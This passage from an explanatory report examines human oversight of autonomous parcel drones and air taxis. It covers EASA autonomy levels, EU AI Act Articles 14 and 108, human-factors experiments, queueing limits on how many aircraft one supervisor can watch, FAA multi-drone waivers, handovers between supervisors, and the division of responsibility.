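Such methods suit functions with a few numerical inputs. The number of possible camera images of just 100 by 100 grey pixels, with 256 shades each, is 24,083 digits long. Even a program that could check them all would need an exact definition of which ones contain a cable. Proof is therefore more useful for the simple monitor around the drone's landing network than for the network itself.

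## What counts as human oversight of a flight

If a developer cannot prove that a landing network will recognise every cable, it may add a person on the ground as a safeguard. How much that person helps depends on what they do during the flight. A remote pilot who steers by camera would catch very different mistakes from a supervisor who receives alerts only in an emergency, although marketing material can describe both as "human oversight".

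### Five arrangements and EASA's levels

The table shows five arrangements, using the example of a parcel drone that arrives to find a new trampoline on its delivery spot.

| Arrangement | What happens over the garden | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| A person flies | The remote pilot steers to another spot by camera | 1A, or 1B if software suggests the spot |
| A person approves each action | The drone proposes a spot and waits for a yes | 1B if the person then steers, 2A if the drone does |
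| A person watches and can override | The drone moves to another spot unless the supervisor stops it | 2A or 2B |
| A person responds only to alerts | The drone chooses a spot and alerts the supervisor only if it finds none | 3A |
| No person acts during the flight | The drone chooses a spot or takes the parcel home | 3B |

The levels come from EASA's guidance on machine learning and depend on who has authority. At level 1, the system informs a person (1A) or helps them choose (1B), but the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. This applies whether the system helps the person reach their own goal (2A) or the two work towards a shared goal (2B). At level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or is not involved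 (3B).

Whether a drone needs a supervisor's approval to act depends on what it does when nobody answers its request. If it goes ahead after 30 seconds of silence, the supervisor can only veto its actions. If it flies home instead, it does need approval, but the company will lose deliveries when the supervisor is busy.

A level describes one AI-based system, so a single flight can involve several levels. The air taxi might avoid other aircraft at level 3B and change its destination at level 2A. A company that calls its aircraft "human-supervised" should specify which functions a person supervises. A drone that runs entirely on conventional hand-written code may have no EASA level, although its supervisor has much the same job.

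### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA's proposed third issue of the guidance, from June 2026, introduces two kinds of oversight for level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the person watching. The third issue is not binding, and its consultation closed in August. The detailed specifications that EASA proposed in November 2025 prepare only for levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

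Remote oversight works only if the system can detect when something is wrong. When two Amazon MK30 drones cut their motors in Oregon, their software had wrongly registered a landing, so it had detected no problem to report.

Delegated oversight closely resembles run-time assurance, with its trusted monitor and backup. A monitor is not affected by boredom and can react in a fraction of a second, but it checks only for conditions its designers anticipated. A person watching a camera feed might notice smoke from a building beside the landing pad, even if nobody had listed smoke as a hazard.

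A developer could also count the same device twice. If a monitor misses one failure in 1,000, listing it as both run-time assurance and oversight could make it appear to reduce the risk by a factor of a million. The second factor of 1,000 would require a second, independent system.

### Articles 14 and 108 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

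- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A stop button suits a factory machine better than an aircraft, which cannot safely halt in the air. The nearest equivalent for the air taxi is an order to land at a pad known to be free.

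Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies to aircraft manufacturers only indirectly. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by aviation law, and Article 14 is not one of them. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, which has applied since 27 July 2026, the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components.

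The original article covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. A 2026 amendment extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists them. According to the amendment's preamble, the Commission must take into account the technical and regulatory features of aviation and must not interfere with existing aviation authorities. EASA drafted its November 2025 specifications in response to the same chapter of the Act.

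The wording of Article 14 is the main argument against delegated oversight. It requires oversight by natural persons, which a technical monitor is not, and nobody can override an aircraft that nobody is watching. It also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and robustness. A better monitor helps meet those other requirements, so it is hard to count it as the human check on the risks that remain.

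Supporters can point out that the article is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its measures must suit the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. If a collision is 11 seconds away, a rule that makes the aircraft wait for a person could lead to deaths. The duty in Article 108 is also weaker than a duty to comply, since the Commission can take a requirement into account and still adapt it.

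Delegated oversight alone probably does not satisfy Article 14 as written. The Commission could still allow it in aviation rules, because Article 108 does not require those rules to copy Article 14. A rule would be easier to defend if it left decisions that must be made within seconds to an independent monitor and gave a person the power to divert the aircraft or stop the operation.

### Five conditions for useful oversight

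A person can make a flight safer only if they have:

1. information about what is going wrong;
2. time to understand it and act;
3. authority to change what the aircraft does;
4. skill to choose and carry out the right action;
5. a better option than the one the machine would take.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA similarly warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

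All five conditions have to hold at once. If each holds 90% of the time and they are independent, all five hold only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time.

A supervisor can also cause accidents by intervening wrongly. Oversight reduces the number of crashes only if

f × s > h

where f is the crash rate without a supervisor, s is the share of those crashes that the supervisor prevents, and h is the rate of crashes that the supervisor causes. Take an aircraft that would crash once in 100,000 flights by itself. A supervisor who prevents 59% of those crashes and causes one in a million flights is well worth having. If engineers then improve the aircraft to one crash in 10 million flights, the same supervisor causes about 17 times as many crashes as they prevent. As the automation improves, the operator therefore has to make harmful interventions rarer, for example by having the aircraft reject a command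 to descend into a building.

The next table applies the conditions to the air taxi. The helicopter in the first event is not broadcasting its position.

| Condition | Helicopter 2 km ahead, head-on | Lost link | Passenger collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A slightly delayed sensor track | The planned route, and perhaps radar | A cabin camera and the other passengers |
| Time | 17 seconds in total | Minutes, but no command can reach the aircraft | Minutes |
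| Authority | Only if the operator allows avoidance commands | Over the pad and other aircraft, but not this one | To divert and to call an ambulance |
| Skill | Judging a closing path on a screen | Coordinating with controllers and pad staff | Basic medical judgement, or a doctor on the line |
| Better option | Rarely | Only on the ground, such as clearing the pad | Often, such as a pad beside a hospital |

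The parcel drone has no passengers, so the closest equivalent to an onboard medical emergency is a customer collapsing in the garden while the drone hovers overhead.

| Condition | Helicopter 1 km ahead, head-on | Lost link | Customer collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A new track on a screen | The last position and the preset route | A camera picture, if anyone is looking |
| Time | 11 seconds in total | Up to four minutes while it flies home | As long as the battery lets it hover |
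| Authority | To order a descent or a turn | Over the home pad and other drones | To hold back the parcel and call for help |
| Skill | Judging a closing path on a screen | Managing the other traffic | Recognising a collapse from above |
| Better option | Rarely | Only on the ground | Yes, because the software may see only an obstacle |

When traffic is at close range, as in the 22-second encounter between a drone and a helicopter, the supervisor has too little time to intervene, even if the other conditions are met. If a helicopter broadcasts its position from 5 km away, the air taxi's supervisor has about 43 seconds, which may be enough. The supervisor can do more good before the flight, by delaying takeoff when a police helicopter is working near the route.

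When the link is lost, the supervisor loses both information about the aircraft and the ability to intervene. A safety case must therefore not rely on the supervisor to handle any failure that could also take down the link, such as a loss of electrical power.

A medical emergency is where a person can add most. Imagine that a passenger has severe chest pain four minutes into a 12-minute flight, and the supervisor calls an ambulance at once:

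| Where the air taxi lands | Flight time | Ambulance arrives after | Treatment starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pad | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Hospital pad | 5 minutes | Not needed | 5 minutes |
| Planned destination | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If a passenger falls seriously ill, a rule to land at the nearest pad would delay treatment. Better software could store the locations of hospitals, but a supervisor can also phone to check that the hospital pad is free and ask the other passengers whether the patient is still breathing. Because the link to the supervisor might fail during the emergency, the cabin also needs a button that diverts the aircraft to a preset hospital pad. Some passengers would press it needlessly, but that would usually delay the flight by only a few minutes.

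### Experiments on people who monitor automation

The conditions describe what a supervisor needs. Experiments have tested whether people notice failures after a long quiet period, and the results are discouraging.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers complete four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four in five when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the failures, so the problem was how the others divided their attention. The automation failed far more often than a certified aircraft system would, and a supervisor who has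 not seen a failure for a year has even less reason to look for one.

Over-trust also affects decisions. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students using it followed that advice about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found a similar problem among airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998), where 25 pilots in a simulator missed roughly half of the events that the automation had failed to report.

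The experiment closest to drone supervision is reported in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013). Participants supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average they were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the time but did well by checking the screen regularly. Distraction therefore matters less when a drone can safely wait for an answer, such as on its home pad, than when it is in front of a helicopter.

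The largest body of evidence on takeover speed comes from cars. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for different conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. These drivers were already in the seat and could see the road by looking up. A remote supervisor first has to work out which aircraft needs help and where it is, so allowing ten seconds for takeover is not pessimistic.

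Defenders of human oversight reply that these results come from badly designed jobs, and some evidence supports them. In the driving studies, drivers took over faster when the alert used sound or vibration as well as a visual signal, and when they had already been through one takeover. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned the gauge-watching to volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the volunteers detected more failures after the automation resumed.

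An alert also has to be right often enough to be useful. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) reviewed 20 studies and found that people did worse with an automated aid than with none when its reliability was below about 70%. This standard is hard to meet for rare faults, because even a good monitor can produce ten false alarms for each real one.

An operator could mix simulated faults into supervisors' shifts to keep them alert and measure their performance. Airports do something similar with X-ray screeners, inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that a supervisor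 would press it in time. By the 3/r rule, an operator would need about 300 surprise trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its supervisors miss fewer than one fault in 100.

Better design helps most when the supervisor has a minute or more, so it does little for close encounters with other aircraft.

### Manual control under Part 108

The proposed Part 108 favours high-level commands and would allow little manual flying. The person overseeing a delivery could order the drone to wait, return or land, but would not normally steer it with a joystick.

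The objection to limiting a remote pilot to a list of commands is that it removes a safeguard. Designers cannot foresee every garden or building site, and a pilot watching the camera feed may see a way out that is not on the list. Manual control would be particularly valuable if a spoofed satellite signal gave the drone a false position. If that position were 200 m off, a command to return home would send the drone to the wrong place, because the command relies on the same signal. A pilot with manual control could ignore the map and steer to an open field by eye.

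The reply is that manual control over a delayed link can itself cause accidents. A simple model shows why. A pilot tries to hold a hovering drone over one spot, and for each metre of drift commands a return speed of K metres per second. The command takes effect after a total delay of τ seconds. The drone settles over the spot only if

K × τ < π/2, or about 1.57

If a pilot commands 3 m/s for each metre of position error and reacts in 0.3 seconds, the product of K and the delay is 0.9, and the drone settles. If the link adds half a second, the product rises to 2.4, and each correction overshoots by more than the last. To prevent this, the pilot would have to keep K below about 2, and gusts would then push the drone further before it came back. Pilots can learn to make a small correction and wait, but the delay on a mobile network is hard to get used to because it varies.

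Accident records also suggest that remote flying is difficult. The FAA report *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) examined accidents with the US Army's Hunter drone, which a pilot beside the runway landed by sight. Among the accidents that involved human factors, nearly half included an error by that pilot during landing, and another fifth included an error during takeoff. These pilots had almost no delay to contend with, but left and right on the controls seemed reversed whenever the drone flew towards them. The record is old and covers a much larger aircraft, so it is weak evidence about how often a modern delivery drone would crash, but it does show that delay is not the only difficulty in remote flying.

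Manual control also depends on the software. A drone with several rotors stays level only because a computer constantly adjusts the motors. The pilot's commands pass through the same computer, so if it fails, the pilot can't control the drone. In the Oregon crashes, no steering command would have helped once the motors had stopped.

Supervisors would also get little practice at flying by hand. The fleet of 20 parcel drones makes 219,000 flights a year. If one flight in 50,000 needed manual control, a team of ten supervisors would handle four or five cases a year, so each person would fly by hand about once every two years. A set of EASA slides on AI published by ICAO includes the risk of de-skilling among the effects that developers should assess. Regular simulator sessions could maintain the skill, but the operator would have to justify their cost for so few flights.

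Short movement commands would preserve most of the safeguard. A supervisor could tell the drone to climb 10 m, move 5 m left or land on a spot shown in the camera image, while its software kept it stable and away from obstacles. Each command would expire after a second or two, so a command delayed in the network could not take effect late. In the spoofing example, the supervisor could still guide the drone to a field in small steps, because none of these commands depends on satellite positioning. A half-second delay would slow the process without making the drone unstable.

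### Oversight of a fleet

People can also oversee the whole fleet by reviewing flight data, pausing operations and approving software. This work takes hours or days, so it suits people much better than a decision they must make within 11 seconds.

Data review can reveal patterns that can't be seen in a single flight. If drones pass within a metre of an undetected cable once in 2,000 deliveries, a supervisor who handles 100 flights a day sees this about once every three weeks and may put it down to bad luck. A reviewer with data from all 600 daily flights finds about nine cases a month and can look for a common cause. EASA suggests that authorities also ask how an operator detects cyber threats and misuse after an AI system enters service.

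The reviewer also needs the authority to act. A safety manager who must get a sales director's consent before grounding the fleet has information and time but no authority. Pausing the parcel drones is simple because the operator can stop launches and every drone is home within minutes. A pause for air taxis should normally stop takeoffs but let aircraft already in the air continue to their reserved pads, because ordering them all to land at once could create the same shortage of pads as a storm.

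Software approval happens even earlier, before an update reaches the fleet. The approver can compare the update's test results with those of the current version, and almost always has a safe alternative, which is to keep the current version for another week. The five conditions are therefore easier to meet here than in flight, provided the approver understands the results and does not lose a bonus for rejecting the update.

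Fleet oversight lets people watch for anomalies and decide to stop using the system, but it does not let them intervene in a flight that is already going wrong, the ability an air taxi passenger would care about most. A developer of a level 3B aircraft might still argue that fleet oversight satisfies Article 14, because a system is "in use" throughout its years of service and people oversee it for all of that time.

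## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Supervising several aircraft divides a person's attention, which makes every condition for useful oversight harder to meet. The usual way to describe the arrangement is the ratio of people to aircraft, which is 2:1 in an airliner cockpit and 1:20 when one supervisor watches 20 drones.

In an m:N operation, a team of m people shares a pool of N aircraft. Three supervisors who share 60 drones have the same average load as three who each watch their own 20, but when they share, whoever is free can answer the next alert.

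### What supervision costs per flight

The table assumes that a drone supervisor costs $40 an hour and an air taxi supervisor $90, and that each always has the full number of aircraft in the air.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Parcel drone, 10-minute flight | Air taxi, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.67 | $18.00 |
| 3 | $2.22 | $6.00 |
| 20 | $0.33 | $0.90 |
| 100 | $0.07 | $0.18 |

With one supervisor per drone, wages alone could exceed the delivery fee. An air taxi with its own supervisor gains a seat but saves little or nothing in wages compared with one that has a pilot on board. Wisk considers a ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft essential to affordable service, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026). Ryan's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (2026) reports that NASA is studying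 remote supervision partly because of operating costs and partly because cargo demand is growing while pilots are in limited supply.

Going from one air taxi per supervisor to three saves $12 a flight, while going from three to 20 saves only about $5 more. An air taxi company can therefore get most of the saving with only a few aircraft per supervisor. A delivery company that earns a few dollars per parcel has more reason to assign each supervisor additional aircraft.

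### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate a person's capacity with a measure called fan-out:

aircraft per person = (time an aircraft can be left alone + time each interaction takes) ÷ time each interaction takes

If a drone can fly alone for five minutes and each interaction takes 30 seconds, one person can supervise (300 + 30) ÷ 30 = 11 drones. The supervisor spends 30 seconds on each drone in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again.

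In practice, two drones can need help at once, which the formula does not account for. A supervisor with 11 drones has no spare time, so one of the two has to wait, and the delay carries over to the rest. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch attention. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to work out where a drone is and what it is doing, each interaction takes 45 seconds and the result drops to seven drones.

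Loss of awareness is harder to put into a formula, so fan-out is best treated as an upper limit. A supervisor who last looked at a drone five minutes ago may not know that the wind has risen since, and may choose a worse landing site as a result.

### Queues and shared causes

Suppose one supervisor watches 20 aircraft. Each aircraft raises an alert every ten hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to handle. That makes two alerts an hour, so the supervisor is busy about 10% of the time. Under the fan-out formula, one person could supervise 201 such aircraft.

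If alerts arrive at random and independently, and handling times also vary randomly, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = average handling time × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the supervisor is busy. An alert waits an average of 20 seconds when b is 10%, seven minutes when b is 70%, and 27 minutes when b is 90%.

If a storm made all 20 aircraft raise an alert at once and the supervisor handled them one at a time, at three minutes each, the last would wait 19 × 3 = 57 minutes. The parcel drone lands with eight minutes of reserve and the air taxi with ten, so most of the aircraft would run out of energy before the supervisor reached them.

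A better estimate of the safe number starts from the time available:

aircraft per person = time before the aircraft must land ÷ time each alert takes

Storms, network outages and faulty updates can affect many aircraft at once, so they determine how many one person can safely supervise. An air taxi at the end of its flight can stay in the air for only ten more minutes. If each alert takes three minutes to handle, a supervisor can deal with three air taxis in that time. On an ordinary day, the same supervisor would be busy only 1.5% of the time, so average workload is a poor guide to how many aircraft are safe to assign.

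Sharing aircraft among a team helps much more when alerts are independent than when they share a cause. If three supervisors share 60 aircraft, the chance that an ordinary alert has to wait falls from one in ten to about one in 270. But if the storm affects all 60 aircraft, the last ones still wait 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes if it affects only 20. A team therefore gains most when its aircraft fly in places with different weather, although each supervisor will then know each place less well.

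An operator can also shorten the queue by launching fewer aircraft when bad weather is forecast, though network outages are not forecast. It can also give supervisors a single command that sends every aircraft to a reserved landing site, which takes no longer to give for 300 aircraft than for three. This works only if the software can land each aircraft safely without individual help. A very high ratio of aircraft to supervisors is therefore acceptable only where the safety case relies very little on the supervisor to rescue any particular flight.

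Experiments also suggest that supervisors struggle most when several events happen at once. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a study in which people recruited online monitored several simulated drones and rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored up to 100. Median scores were 66 and 72.5 in the two easier scenarios, and about 85 when several events happened at once and at least one drone responded wrongly. The simultaneous events and the wrong responses occurred together, so their effects can't be separated, but a storm could well cause both.

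### The Wisk and NASA simulation

Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had tested its 1:3 ratio with NASA. The two organisations linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a full-scale airport control tower simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. One supervisor at a time oversaw three simulated aircraft in the San Francisco Bay Area. The aircraft flew fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, with conventional traffic around them. Air traffic controllers spoke to the supervisors directly and used their existing tools and procedures.

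Wisk and NASA jointly designed the scenarios, which covered routine flights and emergencies. They recorded how quickly supervisors answered radio calls, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors understood the situation. They measured workload with the Task Load Index and the Bedford scale, on which people rate their spare mental capacity.

Wisk's announcement says the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio but gives no figures. As of early December 2026, neither Wisk nor NASA had published the results or the number of supervisors who took part. AIN reports that Wisk did not say when the work might move from the simulator to real flights.

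Using real controllers makes the study more realistic than most laboratory studies. Without results, though, it is evidence that the two organisations could run such an operation in a simulator, but not that it would be safe. The most useful figures would come from any scenario in which all three aircraft needed help at once.

### Radio calls for four to twelve air taxis

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) gives results from an earlier NASA experiment in which twelve licensed pilots each managed either four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven radio calls, for example to ask permission to cross the airspace around San Francisco's main airport.

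With twelve aircraft, the pilots' workload ratings nearly reached the top of the scale. Errors such as using the wrong callsign were common with both four and twelve aircraft. Workload did not differ significantly whether the pilots communicated by voice, text or a mixture of the two.

Saephan and Sadler then used the recorded lengths of the voice calls, which averaged about 14 seconds, to simulate one pilot supervising four to twelve aircraft. They ran 1,000 half-hour simulations for each number of aircraft.

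| Aircraft | Time busy with calls | Average wait before a call | Average longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 5.3 calls |

Going from four aircraft to twelve triples the number of calls but makes the average wait nearly ten times longer. In one run with twelve aircraft, the pilot had no break for eleven and a half minutes.

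Earlier research found that people who control several unmanned vehicles perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In this model, a pilot supervising six to ten aircraft stays within that range. Saephan and Sadler caution that the range may not apply to this kind of work. Their model also covers only routine calls and assumes the pilot switches between aircraft instantly, so a realistic limit would be lower.

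*Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) reports that a NASA working group sees routine voice contact with controllers as a potential barrier to m:N flying. The group discussed ways for such aircraft to operate with less air traffic control, but made no recommendation. Parcel drones largely avoid this problem because controllers do not direct most traffic at 80 m.

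### Wing's pilots with about 76 drones

Delivery drones demand far less of a supervisor, and researchers have tested much higher ratios. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six Wing pilots on the company's simulator. Each pilot supervised roughly 30 drones over the Dallas area for an hour, and later an average of about 76 for another hour. In each session, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two more did, and then the weather turned bad enough that the pilot was supposed to pause deliveries.

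Sensors tracked the pilots' heart rate, breathing, voice and eye movements, and software turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100. The average was about 29 with either number of drones, below the overload threshold of 60. The pilots answered more than 92% of questions about the situation correctly. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

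Six pilots are too few to support such a strong conclusion. All of them flew the larger number of drones second, so practice may have hidden any harm from the increase. Many of the questions were also easy. One asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and the right answer was usually no.

The pilots responded less well to the weather change, the only event that required them to act. In the first session, four of the six had apparently not paused deliveries two minutes after the report changed, and three still had not after more than five minutes. They all knew roughly when the new report would arrive. Most did better in the second session, probably because they had learned what to look for. These lapses happened with about 30 drones and a comfortable workload, so a low workload score is weak evidence of good oversight.

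The pilots' job also explains why the number of drones mattered so little. Wing's software assigns the orders and flies the deliveries. A pilot can pause all launches with a single command or, rarely, order a drone to land immediately. The experiment left out landing orders, so it tested how well people monitor a largely self-sufficient fleet, not whether they can rescue several drones at once.

### The display and the task

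Screen design also affects how many aircraft one person can supervise. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) note in *Multi-UAS HITL* that NASA's first detect-and-avoid research assumed no more than one aircraft per pilot. A traffic alert that is clear on a screen with one aircraft may be ambiguous on a screen with ten, because the supervisor first has to see which aircraft it concerns.

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center ran simulations in which people monitored several aircraft, and also showed the participants still pictures of a display with ten aircraft, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The participants said that watching ten would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

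A consultant who heard the presentation took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the answer depends on what the operator has to do. His more cautious view fits the evidence better, since the participants were giving opinions about a picture and nobody had measured their performance with ten aircraft. The difference in tasks also helps explain how Wing's pilots could watch 76 drones comfortably while NASA's pilots struggled with twelve air taxis.

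### Ratios the FAA has approved

Standard US rules let a remote pilot fly only one small drone at a time, so companies that want each pilot to fly more need a waiver. Four FAA waivers from 2025 set very different limits. The *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline allowed six drones, and the certificate for Manna, another delivery company, allowed ten. Wing's May certificate allowed 50, and its September certificate allowed 100.

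| Company and dates | Drones per remote pilot | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline, January 2025 to September 2028 | 6 | A working parachute, a height of at least 150 feet (46 m), and one operating area per pilot at a time |
| Manna, August 2025 to December 2027 | 10 | A working parachute, a height of 130 to 210 feet (40 to 64 m), and steady wind of at most 7 m/s |
| Wing, May to August 2025 | 50 | Only in areas closed to everyone except participants |
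| Wing, September 2025 to September 2029 | 100 | Observers who watch the airspace for at least 2 miles (3.2 km) around drones in flight, and no hovering over bystanders |

All four waivers require that a failure in one drone not endanger the others. Wing's and Manna's drones also need an independent system that can end the flight safely within the operating area if the control system fails. These conditions directly address the risks that a single cause makes several drones fail and that a drone needs action before a person can respond.

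Wing may not use its 100-drone waiver to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's line of sight, so it does not set the ratio of drones to pilots for the company's ordinary deliveries. The waiver also requires observers, so the operation needs more than one person for 100 drones.

Paid deliveries beyond line of sight need a separate air carrier certificate. Saephan and Sadler report that five US operators had one by November 2024 and could fly several drones per pilot in limited areas. Wing says its pilots oversee many simultaneous flights across whole service areas, and that no human is involved in an individual flight unless something goes wrong. DroneXL lists an FAA approval for a higher ratio of aircraft to pilots at Wing's site in Christiansburg, Virginia, as early as December 2021.

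There is much less data to compare for passenger aircraft. EHang's figures for its trial operations give the number of flights, not how many aircraft each person on the ground was watching, so they are not evidence for any particular ratio.

The proposed Part 108 would not set a standard number either. The FAA says it would evaluate each proposal to fly several drones individually. This lets it consider the software, the airspace and the supervisor's tasks, which matter more than the number alone. But a company cannot know in advance which ratio the FAA will approve, and its whole business may depend on it.

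Simulation could make such decisions more consistent. Unmanned Airspace reports that NASA's working group is developing models of when people need to intervene, which operators could run thousands of times before applying for approval. The models would have to include storms and outages that affect many aircraft at once, or they would make high ratios look safer than they are.

### Why passengers call for a lower ratio

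Having to queue for a supervisor's help puts air taxi passengers at risk, while for parcel drones the delay usually means late parcels and perhaps some broken drones.

Passengers also create work unrelated to the aircraft. A supervisor who is talking to someone with chest pain cannot sensibly break off to answer another alert. Suppose the conversation lasts ten minutes and each of the supervisor's other aircraft raises an alert once every ten hours on average. With three air taxis per supervisor, the chance that at least one of the other two needs help during the call is about 3%. With 20 per supervisor, the chance that at least one of the other 19 does is about 27%.

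A single event can also prompt passengers in several aircraft to call for help at once. Rough air over a city, for example, might frighten people in several cabins into pressing the call button within the same minute. A model that counts only technical alerts would miss this queue of calls, because none of the aircraft would have a fault. An operator could have separate staff answer routine calls, but someone has to decide quickly which calls are routine.

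### Handing an aircraft to a colleague

Teams can make such moments easier by moving aircraft between supervisors. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* lists takeoff, landing, mechanical failures and crowded airspace as possible reasons for a handover. The working group that Lacher describes also considered taking an aircraft out of the shared pool and giving it a dedicated remote pilot.

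A safe handover has several steps:

1. The first supervisor offers the aircraft and explains its position, its energy reserve, any fault and any instructions from controllers.
2. The second supervisor confirms that information and accepts the aircraft.
3. The system transfers command, so that only one control station can steer the aircraft at any moment.
4. The second supervisor checks that the aircraft responds and that controllers know whom to call.

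If nobody accepts the handover, the aircraft must stay with the first supervisor. Otherwise, each supervisor may believe the other is supervising it. The handover also takes time, and the air taxi flies 1.7 km in 30 seconds.

The equipment can cause an accident during a handover even when both people know who is in charge. In April 2006, a US border agency's Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot moved control from a frozen console to a second one. A lever on the second console was in the fuel cutoff position, so the engine stopped. A control station should therefore compare its settings with the aircraft's before it takes control.

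In an emergency, it is usually better for the supervisor to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand the others to a colleague. The supervisor already understands the problem, and the colleague needs much less explanation to take over an aircraft that is flying normally. The exception is a problem that needs a specialist, such as a pilot trained to guide a damaged aircraft by short commands.

The colleagues must also be able to take on more aircraft. Suppose four supervisors have three air taxis each, and one air taxi has an emergency. Its supervisor keeps that aircraft and hands over the other two, so the other three supervisors share 11, and two of them have four each. If one of those three then has an emergency as well, the remaining two have five each. An operator that wants to fly at 1:3 with this team should therefore test its supervisors at 1:4 and 1:5 as well.

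## How responsibility is divided among operators, remote pilots and manufacturers

One supervisor can hand an aircraft to another in under a minute. If it then crashes, several parties may be responsible in different ways. One person may have been in control, another may have broken a rule, and a company may have to pay.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the parcel drone's software chooses a garden for an emergency landing, and the drone breaks a greenhouse.

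| Sense | Meaning | Who has it here | Can software have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Carrying out the action | The software | Yes |
| Legal authority | The right to start, change or stop the flight | The remote pilot | No |
| Liability | The duty to pay for harm | The company, and perhaps the manufacturer | No |
| Blame | Deserving criticism or punishment | Anyone who was careless | No |

Legal authority belongs to people and companies, because a regulator can give them a certificate and order them to stop flying. A designer can let software choose the landing site, but someone with legal authority must have allowed the flight on those terms. Software cannot be liable because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so a court can only punish a person or a company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated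 robots, but the EU has not created that status.

Automating a task leaves authority, liability and blame with people and companies, though not necessarily all with the same one. A company may have to pay for damage even if everyone was careful.

### The airline model

Under US rules, an airline captain is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency, the captain may break other rules as far as the situation requires.

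On scheduled flights, the captain shares responsibility with a dispatcher on the ground. Both must sign a release before departure, and may do so only if both believe the flight will be safe. According to the FAA's proposed rule *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), dispatchers must hold an FAA certificate. They plan the route, monitor the flight and the weather, and pass information to the captain. Their job is the closest existing airline job to that of a supervisor on the ground.

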